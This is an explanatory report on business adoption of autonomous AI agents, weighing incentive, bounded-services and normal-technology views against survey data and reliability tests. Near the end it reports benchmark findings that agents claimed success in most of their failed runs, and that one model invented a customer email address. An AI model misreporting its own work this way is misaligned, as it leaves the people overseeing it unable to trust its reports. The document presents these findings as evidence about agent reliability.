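# Do Businesses Actually Adopt Autonomous AI Agents? The Market Evidence

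## What an autonomous agent is, and why people disagree about demand for it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools to act outside the conversation, such as by sending an email, editing a database or making a payment. Tool-like AI answers or advises when asked, and leaves the action to a person. Most agents sold today run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software companies sell agents to businesses for work such as customer service and programming.

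Since the early 2010s, people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued over whether people would settle for tools or insist on agents. Some make the incentive argument, that competition pushes developers and users towards agents because agents are more useful and cheaper to run. Its critics expect businesses to buy narrow services and keep people in control of them. The debate began before there was a market for agents, but businesses have since begun to provide evidence.

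### One refund, four levels of autonomy

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her £40 back. The shop could use AI in four ways:

- The AI drafts a reply. An employee looks up the order, decides whether to refund it and makes the payment.
- The AI looks up the order, compares it with the returns policy and proposes a £40 refund. The employee makes the payment.
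- The AI prepares the payment and issues it once an employee clicks "approve".
- The AI checks the order, pays the customer and writes to her. Employees learn of it from a log, if they look.

An AI that drafts a reply or proposes a refund is tool-like, since a person still sends the reply or issues the refund. An AI that issues the refund itself is an agent, even if a person has to click to approve it first. That approval step puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves or checks the system's work before it takes effect. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person approving, checking or redirecting it. For example, a shop might let its agent issue refunds of up to £50 alone and require approval above that.

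Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The framework adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, which sorts agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs every action. A collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, meets a high-risk step or needs permission. An observer can read the logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

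These labels are coarse. "Approver" applies whether a shop requires an employee to approve every refund or only those above £500, although the employee's job is very different in each case. Researchers also disagree about the top of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng and colleagues place two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at the observer level. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a company "uses autonomous agents" unless they know which actions still need a person. Commercial usage is even looser. The consultancy McKinsey uses its own definition when it surveys companies, and some vendors sell ordinary chatbots as agents, which the research firm Gartner calls agent washing.

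### The incentive argument

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the tool side its standard example, Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver may take or ignore. Karnofsky described both tools and agents as starting by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Because programmers can usually separate the two steps, he expected that even very advanced AI could run as a tool, with most of the benefit and much less danger.

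The essayist Gwern Branwen tried to refute this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen's economic case starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about bottlenecks. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Branwen's example of automated share trading, if a human overseer causes half the delay, the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The same limit applies to the kettle refund. If the AI needs a minute to prepare it and the employee needs a minute to check it, even a perfect, instant AI only halves the total time. The employee's check then accounts for all the remaining time and wage cost, so better AI makes the employee look more expensive by comparison.

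Branwen uses the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance, to answer the objection that the employee catches mistakes. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the machine to check for blunders. Later, the humans contributed by choosing among the machine's suggestions, and from around 2007 human errors, even mouse slips, increasingly decided games. People who only supervise also lose the skill they need to supervise well. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, and the programs had become far stronger than the people checking them. Amdahl's law has no term for the cost of an error, so how far the chess example applies to refunds depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much each mistake costs.

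Branwen also argues that freedom to act makes a system more capable, even at answering questions, because the system can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult. AlphaGo, the Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help.

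This case is weaker for a business than it looks. An AI that searches the order history, queries the warehouse and tests its own conclusions gains nearly all of the capability that Branwen describes, and a business can allow all of that without letting the AI spend money. Only the purely economic argument is relevant to whether the AI should be allowed to spend.

Branwen concludes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". Travellers, for example, want to be at their destination, and directions are a poor substitute. Branwen grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or even stop adoption, but holds that the pressure to adopt agents never goes away. Slow adoption alone would therefore not refute the argument. It would be stronger counter-evidence if businesses could get reliable agents, faced no legal obstacle,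 and still preferred tools.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view more cautiously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He defines agentic planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world, such as when a person plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He argues that much of what people want done involves this kind of planning, including creating and selling profitable products, and that AI that could not plan would be severely limited. His definition differs from the one used for the refund, because a system that only answers questions can count as an agent if it uses planning to reach the answer. The usefulness of planning therefore does not by itself show that businesses will let AI act unsupervised.

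Carlsmith raises several of the objections himself. Many tasks, such as translation, seem to need no planning of this kind, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. He thinks people have often been wrong to infer that AI will need an ability because humans use it for a task. A firm could even automate a chief executive's planning with separate modules that generate plans, forecast earnings and predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. People could do some of those steps. He still expects pressure towards fuller automation, as humans increasingly slow down faster systems.

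In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more recent version of the incentive argument without hedging. They write that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. In this form, the argument is a claim about customers, so evidence about customers can count against it.

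### The case for bounded services and human control

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that demand does not favour general agents. He says buyers want a task done, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and care about the scope, quality and reliability of the service and how much time, money and effort it takes. He argues that a collection of specialised services can meet those wants, including the want for new services, and that its parts are easier to test, replace and check against one another than a single general agent that rewrites itself. He concludes that such an agent offers "no compelling value".

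Drexler's account of oversight contradicts the picture of people as a bottleneck. In design work, he argues, finding out what people want is part of the job, so their involvement adds value. In medical research, law and institutional rules make human oversight part of the task. Where there is competition, he separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. He expects AI to take direct control of tactical decisions that reward speed, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and an AI that could make them well could also offer people excellent options. Drexler thus accepts Branwen's trading example but disputes how much of the economy resembles it. Under his distinction, a £40 refund looks like a tactical decision, but the returns policy doesn't.

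Drexler opposed something very different from the products now on sale. The services he describes explicitly include stable agents with bounded tasks, such as an agent that only handles refunds. A boom in such agents would therefore fit his account as well as it fits Branwen's.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, address today's businesses more directly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) accepts much of the incentive argument. If a person must approve every action, they write, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the arrangement either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. They disagree with Branwen about what replaces it. Other industries already use many controls that fall between approving every action and approving none, including audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions, and access restricted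 to what the task requires. The shop could stay in control without approving each refund by capping the amount, giving the agent access only to the returns account, halting it after an unusual run of payments, and passing odd cases to an employee.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to favour such arrangements, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the cautious company, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These are only a few companies, in an industry where crashes make the news and regulators can revoke permits. Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and the market did not punish them. Refunds resemble both cases. The shop loses money when it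 pays a refund wrongly, but when it wrongly refuses one, the customer bears the loss and may leave without complaining, so the shop has less reason to look for the error.

They also doubt that agents are ready. They describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system may be able to do a task but fails too often for anyone to depend on it. Reliability here means behaving correctly every time the task is run. Developers of game-playing programs closed the gap by letting the programs make millions of harmless mistakes, but in customer service, which the paper mentions, each mistake reaches a real customer.

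They argue that even reliable agents would spread slowly, because businesses must rearrange work around a new technology before they benefit much from it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines to suit it. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, but they still hold this view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, the shop is held back less by the model than by its undocumented returns rules, its old payment software and the question of who is responsible for a wrong refund.

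### Business demand and developers' other motives

Developers might build agents even if few businesses wanted them. In Carlsmith's analogy, if people will pay for tables and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer asked for one. Similarly, the cheapest way to build AI that handles many tasks may be to train a general planner. Planning may also emerge unintentionally in systems that developers train hard for something else. In either case, customers who pay for competence also get agency, so a rising number of agent users does not necessarily mean that businesses want autonomy.

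Developers may also want agents for themselves, above all to automate AI research. A company that expects agents to speed up its research has reason to build them even if its customers don't want them. The strength of this motive depends partly on whether agents can do the work, which Kapoor and colleagues treat as a separate empirical question. They see rapid progress on research tasks with easily verified answers, but expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced in their first open-ended tests. Drexler argued that automating AI research does not require general agents, because specialised tools can do it while people set the objectives and monitor the work without taking part in each step.

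Market surveys measure only business demand. Low demand would weaken the claim that developers build agents because customers want them, but laboratories could still build agents for their own use.

### What each view implies for the market

These writers discussed incentives, not survey percentages, but their arguments lead to different expectations about how many businesses use agents, whether agent projects last, and how much autonomy businesses give agents.

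| View | Number of users | Survival of projects | Autonomy granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive argument (Branwen, Carlsmith) | Rises quickly once agents are not much worse than tools, as rivals copy early users | Early failures are common but temporary; companies try again with better agents | Human checks fall away, soonest where speed or labour cost matters most |
| Bounded services (Drexler) | High for agents with one defined task, low for general-purpose ones | Narrow projects outlast broad ones | Wide in fast, routine decisions; people keep policy and high stakes |
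| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Many companies experiment; deep use lags capability by years | Unreliable or poorly controlled projects fail; survivors have reorganised the work | Approval of each action gives way to limits, monitoring and audits |

Some findings would do little to settle the disagreement. Many cancelled projects would fit the normal-technology view best, but Branwen could attribute them to immature products. Branwen, Narayanan and Kapoor would all expect people to approve fewer actions one by one. Branwen disagrees with the other two about whether spending caps, restricted access and human intervention will remain once those approvals are gone, and counting the companies that use agents cannot answer that question.

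## How many businesses use AI agents

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI agents range from 17% to 62%. Much of the gap comes from differences in who answered each survey and what the surveyors counted. McKinsey's surveys are the best guide to change over time, because the firm asked a similar mix of people similar questions two years in a row.

### McKinsey's surveys of 2025 and 2026

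*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a McKinsey survey of 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations, conducted in June and July 2025. Of these respondents, 23% worked for organisations that were scaling agents, McKinsey's term for use beyond experiments and pilots, and another 39% for organisations that had begun to experiment. Those totals make agents sound more common than they were, because an organisation counted as scaling even if it was expanding its use of agents in only one business function, such as IT or marketing. Most of the organisations scaling agents were doing so in only one or two functions, and no more than 10% of respondents reported scaling in any given function.

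Over the following year, nearly all the growth came from large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, while at smaller ones it stayed at about 22%. The share of large companies with no agents at all fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the rise seems to have come from companies that were already trying agents out in 2025.

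In 2026, the share of respondents who reported scaling agents in individual functions was still small: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. At technology companies, the share for software engineering was 31%.

When McKinsey asked about coding agents by name, about two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling them, roughly double the 10% who reported scaling agents in software engineering. At large organisations, the share scaling coding agents was 31%. The gap may exist partly because some coding happens in IT departments, but people who use coding agents may also not think of them when asked about "agents" in general.

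In the 2026 questionnaire, an agent is an AI system "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". It must also act in the real world and run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on whether a person approves its actions, so the online shop that lets AI issue refunds would count as using an agent even if an employee approved every payment. The rise from 27% to 40% therefore shows that more large companies use capable systems, but not how closely they supervise them.

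### Gartner, KPMG and the Census Bureau

*What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports a much lower figure from Gartner's survey of technology executives. In that survey, 17% of organisations had deployed agents, and most deployments were narrow. More than 60% expected to deploy them within two years, the steepest planned rise of any emerging technology in the survey.

The *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, reports higher figures. In April and May, KPMG surveyed 204 senior leaders at US organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. In this group, 53% had deployed agents: 29% were scaling them across several functions, 18% were coordinating several agents across workflows, and 6% were developing or introducing systems of several agents. Another 35% were running pilots, which KPMG does not count as deployment.

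Blake's *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (2026) reported in October that 62% of large enterprises were deploying agents. KPMG's own releases from the first half of the year give lower figures for large US companies, 55% in the first quarter and 53% in the second. For companies in 20 countries, KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) gives a first-quarter total of 59%, including the 27% that were coordinating several agents. The 62% may come from a later survey, but the 53% is the safer figure because KPMG has published the sample and dates behind it.

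In KPMG's US surveys, deployment of AI agents rose steeply and then levelled off. *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) put deployment at 42% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 11% two quarters earlier. The drop from 55% to 53% in 2026 is too small to show a real decline, because even a random sample of 204 people has a margin of error of about seven points. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, KPMG's figure rose by 11 points, close to the 13 points McKinsey found at large companies over a similar period.

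Some of KPMG's respondents may use the word "agent" loosely. When KPMG asked how agents help departments work together, 64% chose aligning shared goals and measures of success, while 48% chose automating workflows that cross departments. Aligning goals is hard to picture as a task that software plans and carries out.

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they have recently used AI of any kind, but it has no figure for agents. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. The share then rose to 24.6% in early October and 25.0% at the start of November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

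From November 2025 to February 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau added a longer set of questions about AI to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025). The questionnaire covers 15 business functions, effects on staffing and reasons for not using AI, but has no question about agents. The phrase "virtual agents" appears only in lists of examples of AI, alongside items such as voice recognition.

The closest substitute for a count of agents is a survey question about whether AI took over an employee's task, helped with one, or did something new. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function and that 66% of those firms used it only to help with existing tasks. At most about 6% of all firms, then, used AI to take over tasks or do something new. In a poster on the same research, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026)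 report that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number. These figures don't measure agent use directly, because simple software can take over a task and an agent can help with one. But they suggest that AI rarely took over work at US firms last winter.

The 60% in Gartner's survey who expected to deploy agents may not all do so, because businesses' predictions about AI have not always been accurate. Last winter, 22% of firms in the Census survey expected to be using AI within six months, and by the summer 21% to 22% were. McKinsey's respondents faced a harder question and were less accurate: in 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Gartner's respondents predicted a far bigger change than the Census firms did, from 17% to 60% in two years.

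### Why the figures disagree

Company size explains part of the disagreement. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of workers. By contrast, 36% of McKinsey's respondents in 2026 worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and KPMG surveyed only people at organisations of that size.

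Larger firms use more AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six consecutive Census surveys to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. McKinsey found that 40% of the large companies it surveyed were scaling agents, about the same as the share of large firms in the Census surveys that used any AI. Both results can be right because they describe different businesses, and a company with $1 billion in revenue is usually much bigger than one with 250 employees.

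Adoption also varies by industry, even among companies of similar size. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) includes a separate sample of 100 leaders in asset management and private equity, all from organisations above the same $1 billion threshold. Only 19% of those organisations had deployed agents.

Statisticians can also weight the same answers by firm or by employee. If nine firms have five employees each and don't use AI, and a tenth has 455 employees and does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the employees work for a firm that does. Allen compares the Census figure of 18% of firms with a late-2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which implies that 78% of the labour force works at firms using AI.

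Allen attributes much of that gap to the samples and the weighting. In the Census working paper, weighting the data by employment raised the share from 18% to 32%. That closes less than a quarter of the 60-point gap, which suggests that most of it has causes other than weighting.

Survey results may differ partly because of who answers. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would inflate surveys of executives such as KPMG's. In the Census survey, about 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Only around 10% of the businesses the Census contacted during the supplement replied. That produced about 117,000 responses, but firms that answer government questionnaires may differ from firms that don't.

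The wording of the question can matter even more. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions", which includes office work such as marketing and accounts. The overall share rose from just under 10% in September to about 17% in the first survey with the new question. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's averages rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026. Joining the two series would therefore show a boom that came largely from the change of question. In October 2026 the Bureau reworded the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. This time the share barely moved, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, probably because the new question explained the term and still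 covered the same activities.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey 2025, by Singla and colleagues | 1,993 people at organisations of all sizes | Scaling agents in at least one function | 23% |
| McKinsey 2026, by Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at organisations of all sizes | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% above $1 billion in revenue, 22% below |
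| Gartner | Technology executives | Agents deployed | 17% |
| KPMG, second quarter of 2026 | 204 leaders at US organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue | Agents deployed, excluding pilots | 53% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | US employers, mostly small | AI of any kind in the past two weeks | 17–20% |

Roughly 40% to 55% of very large companies have taken agents beyond pilots. On the Census measure, no more than 25% of all US employers use AI of any kind, so the share that have taken agents beyond pilots must be below 25%.

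### What businesses spend and what they get back

Spending should be a better test of demand than survey answers, because companies can easily call something an agent. But the amounts companies report mostly cover AI as a whole. KPMG's US respondents planned to spend an average of $202 million on AI over the following year, up from $124 million in the last quarter of 2025. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 28% of respondents said AI took more than a tenth of their organisation's technology budget, and 60% expected investment in AI to rise. Blake cites a Deloitte forecast that the "autonomous enterprise" market, worth $8.5 billion in 2026, will be roughly four to five times as large by 2030. This market is closer to agents, but the forecast comes from a firm that sells AI consulting and gives little evidence of what buyers have already paid.

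In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the equivalent itself with coding agents. At technology companies the share was 41%. These purchasing decisions are firmer evidence than trials because they take more commitment.

Wider use of agents at large companies has not yet increased the share that report a financial return from AI. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, compared with 39% in 2025, which McKinsey treats as no change. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its value significant, the same as the year before. The question covers all AI, so it cannot isolate the effect of agents, and an agent introduced in the spring would hardly show up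 in a company's annual profits by June.

Individual employees are more positive. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

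Running costs also limit the use of agents. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had restricted its use of AI because of operating costs, and about one in ten said this of agents. Agents are expensive to run because they take many steps to finish a job. Blake reports a McKinsey estimate that an agent's workflow needs five to 30 times as much computing as a chatbot query. If a chatbot's reply costs the online shop 1p, an agent handling the kettle refund might cost 5p to 30p. A minute's work by an employee on £15 an hour costs 25p, so the agent could save the shop money, but only if the employee doesn't spend that minute checking its work.

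Nearly half of large organisations had narrowed, delayed or paused agent deployments after operating costs began to exceed the value they produced, according to PPC Land's (2026) report on a KPMG survey of 2,145 senior leaders worldwide. Only 7% said they had reached an established return on investment. But cost limits can also be a sign of heavy use. In McKinsey's survey, the companies that earn the most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had constrained their use of coding agents.

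### How the numbers fit each view

Branwen's incentive argument implies that companies should quickly copy their rivals. The 13-point rise in agent use at McKinsey's large companies fits that argument, as does the spread of coding agents. The smaller companies fit it badly, because they also face competition and pay wages, yet their use of agents did not grow. They may lack the staff to set agents up, or they may be following a year or two behind. If their use stays flat for another year while better agents are on sale, it will be harder to argue that they are only late in copying their rivals.

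Drexler expected demand for agents with one defined task. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, most organisations that were scaling agents did so in only one or two functions, and Gartner also describes most deployments as narrow. This is weak support for Drexler's prediction, because a company that eventually wanted agents everywhere would also start with one department. The share of KPMG's respondents who coordinate several agents doubled in a quarter, from 9% to 18%. This need not mean a move away from narrow services, and it is also compatible with Drexler's view, because his alternative to a single general agent was a collection of specialised ones.

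Narayanan and Kapoor can cite as evidence the flat profits and the many companies that have agents but have not scaled them. McKinsey's survey also fits their view that the benefits follow reorganisation, since nearly three-quarters of the most successful AI users had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But the successful group has only 92 members, and well-run companies might be better at both redesigning work and making money. The speed of adoption at large companies is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, unless scaling agents in one or two departments counts as the shallow, early use they expected to come first.

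## Gartner's cancellation forecast and the reliability of agents

A company that reports using agents in one year's survey may have dropped them by the next. The best-known claim about how long agent projects last is Gartner's June 2025 forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 (Gartner, 2025). Gartner cited escalating costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. This was a prediction rather than a finding that agents had failed, and Gartner made it alongside predictions of rapid growth.

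### What Gartner predicted

Anushree Verma, an analyst at Gartner, described most agent projects of the time as early experiments, driven by hype and often misapplied. She thought the models of 2025 could not achieve complex business goals on their own or follow nuanced instructions over time. Better models could fix that, but they would not address her other objection, that many of the jobs companies gave to agents did not need one. A shop that only wants to tell customers its opening hours, for example, does not need an agent.

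Gartner also accused many vendors of "agent washing", or relabelling other products as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies claiming to sell agents really did. Even if "thousands" means 2,000, more than nine in ten were selling something else. Gartner did not publish the list or explain how a vendor qualified, so nobody outside the firm can check the number. If it is roughly right, some of the cancelled projects will never have involved an agent. Suppose the online shop buys a relabelled chatbot, finds that it cannot issue refunds and ends the contract. That would count as a cancelled "agentic AI project" even though the shop still wants an agent.

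In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that by 2028 agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from none in 2024. It also expected a third of business software applications to include agents by then, up from less than 1%. The Cyprus Mail reported both growth predictions but did not list inadequate risk controls among the causes of cancellation. That cause matters for the incentive argument because even an agent whose value justifies its cost needs adequate risk controls before a company can safely let it act.

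### What the forecast rests on

Gartner's 40% forecast is its analysts' judgement. Gartner refers its clients to a longer report, but its public announcement contains no method and no count of past cancellations. The announcement does include a poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar in January 2025, which some accounts treat as the source of the forecast. The poll was about investment, so nobody can derive a cancellation rate from it. Of those who answered, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all. The remaining 31% were waiting or unsure.

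Gartner also left "project" and "cancelled" undefined. A project could be one employee's two-week trial or a system that serves every customer. Suppose the shop tries refund agents from three vendors, keeps the best and drops the other two. It has cancelled two-thirds of its projects if each trial counts as a project, but if the three trials count as one project, that project succeeded.

The use of agents can grow quickly even if companies cancel many of their projects. If companies start 100 projects one year and 200 the next, and eventually cancel 40% of each group, the number of surviving projects rises from 60 to 180. The total falls only when companies cancel more projects than they start. The forecast could therefore come true while business use of agents triples, which would be consistent with Branwen's expectation that companies will fail early and try again.

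### How often companies give up

Companies abandon many AI projects of all kinds. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This is a share of firms, so it cannot be compared directly with Gartner's share of projects. A firm that dropped one project out of 20 counts the same as a firm that dropped all of them.

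*2027年AI趋势转向结果* (2026), a Chinese article from 虎嗅网 on business trends in AI, reports that IBM found only 25% of AI projects delivered the return executives had expected, and 16% were rolled out across the whole company. If three-quarters of AI projects fall short of expected returns, a 40% cancellation rate for agents would be unremarkable.

Many companies continue with AI projects that fall short of their goals. In the summer of 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 413 people in charge of marketing technology, 81% of whom were piloting or using agents. Among those with agents, 45% said that vendors' products did not perform as promised, yet 89% expected their agent projects to bring significant benefits. Moore (2026) reports in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* that only 3% of organisations told Gartner that AI had met their targets for output and cost.

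Gartner has since forecast both growth and retreat. Two months after the cancellation forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that the average Fortune 500 company would use over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. A company with that many agents could shut down thousands a year and still be a heavy user.

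In another forecast, issued in May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents after incidents exposed gaps in governance. This forecast is easy to confuse with the first because both use the 40% figure, but it counts companies, including those that keep their agents running with less freedom. If the shop's agent paid a string of false claims and the shop went back to approving each refund, the shop would count even though its project had survived.

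Gartner analyst Hironori Hayashi repeated the original forecast at a conference in August 2026, with the same figure, deadline and three causes, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). He also warned that vendors were moving from fixed fees to usage-based charges, which can push costs far above what a buyer expected. The Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reports another Gartner forecast, that 70% of enterprises will by 2028 abandon agents built by a vendor's own engineers. Gartner expects costs to rise quickly and customers to struggle to develop the systems once the engineers leave. The deadline for the original forecast is still a year away, and without a definition of "cancelled" it may be impossible to tell even then whether the forecast was right.

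Two companies' retreats show why the definition matters. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls, but the staff union said calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting it had misjudged whether it still needed the roles. The payments company Klarna had said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant.

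Both companies pulled back from replacing people with AI but did not abandon the technology, so a count of cancelled projects would probably miss them. Their reversals are better evidence against full automation than an abandoned pilot would be, because both companies had tried the systems on real customers. Gartner (2026) expects more such reversals, predicting that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at higher cost.

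### How small errors accumulate

An agent has more chances to fail on a task with more steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and all *n* steps must succeed, the agent completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it would have to succeed on 99.9% of steps.

This calculation assumes that errors are never corrected, but agents can detect and fix some of their mistakes. The table shows the effect of these corrections for an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps.

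| Share of errors repaired | Ten-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% |
| Half | 95% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% |

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that misunderstands one clause of a returns policy may get every refund under that clause wrong and all the others right. A company can work around a predictable weakness by sending those cases to an employee. Random errors are harder to manage because the company has to check everything to find them.

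In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that agents made some such repairs and missed others. They built a simulated online retailer of computer parts and gave AI models 150 customer-support tasks to complete without help. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards made by "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database listed as "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop did not stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched another way. In another task, the same model looked up a customer with an email address it had invented, but corrected itself when the search failed.

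In those cases, a failed search gave the agent a clue, but other mistakes produce none. The researchers asked GPT-5 to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It retrieved a message from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's purchase and mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 failed to conclude that this was a return, and no software error prompted it to look again.

Agents often report success when they have failed. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks models on office workflows that span several applications, and in one analysis of failed runs, agents claimed success in 72% of failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91% by Google's Gemini. Zapier sells automation software and designed the test, but the pattern is a problem for any company that relies on agents to report their own mistakes. Agents also need to catch errors in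 time, because money refunded to the wrong customer may not be recoverable, even though a wrong database search wastes only a few seconds.

### Tests of agents at work

Tests at the end of 2024 and during 2025 found agents far from ready to work alone. One of the earliest, TheAgentCompany, places an agent in a simulated software firm with internal websites, code repositories, chat tools and simulated colleagues. In its first results, from December 2024, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks. A year later, the best model in the computer-parts shop, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the time. The two percentages come from different tasks, so they don't measure how much agents improved.

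The Remote Labor Index does allow a comparison over time. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index launched in 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the newer agents, passed on 15.8%, about double the 8.3% for Opus 4.8, but still failed on about five projects in six. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so the improvement is not due to the models alone.

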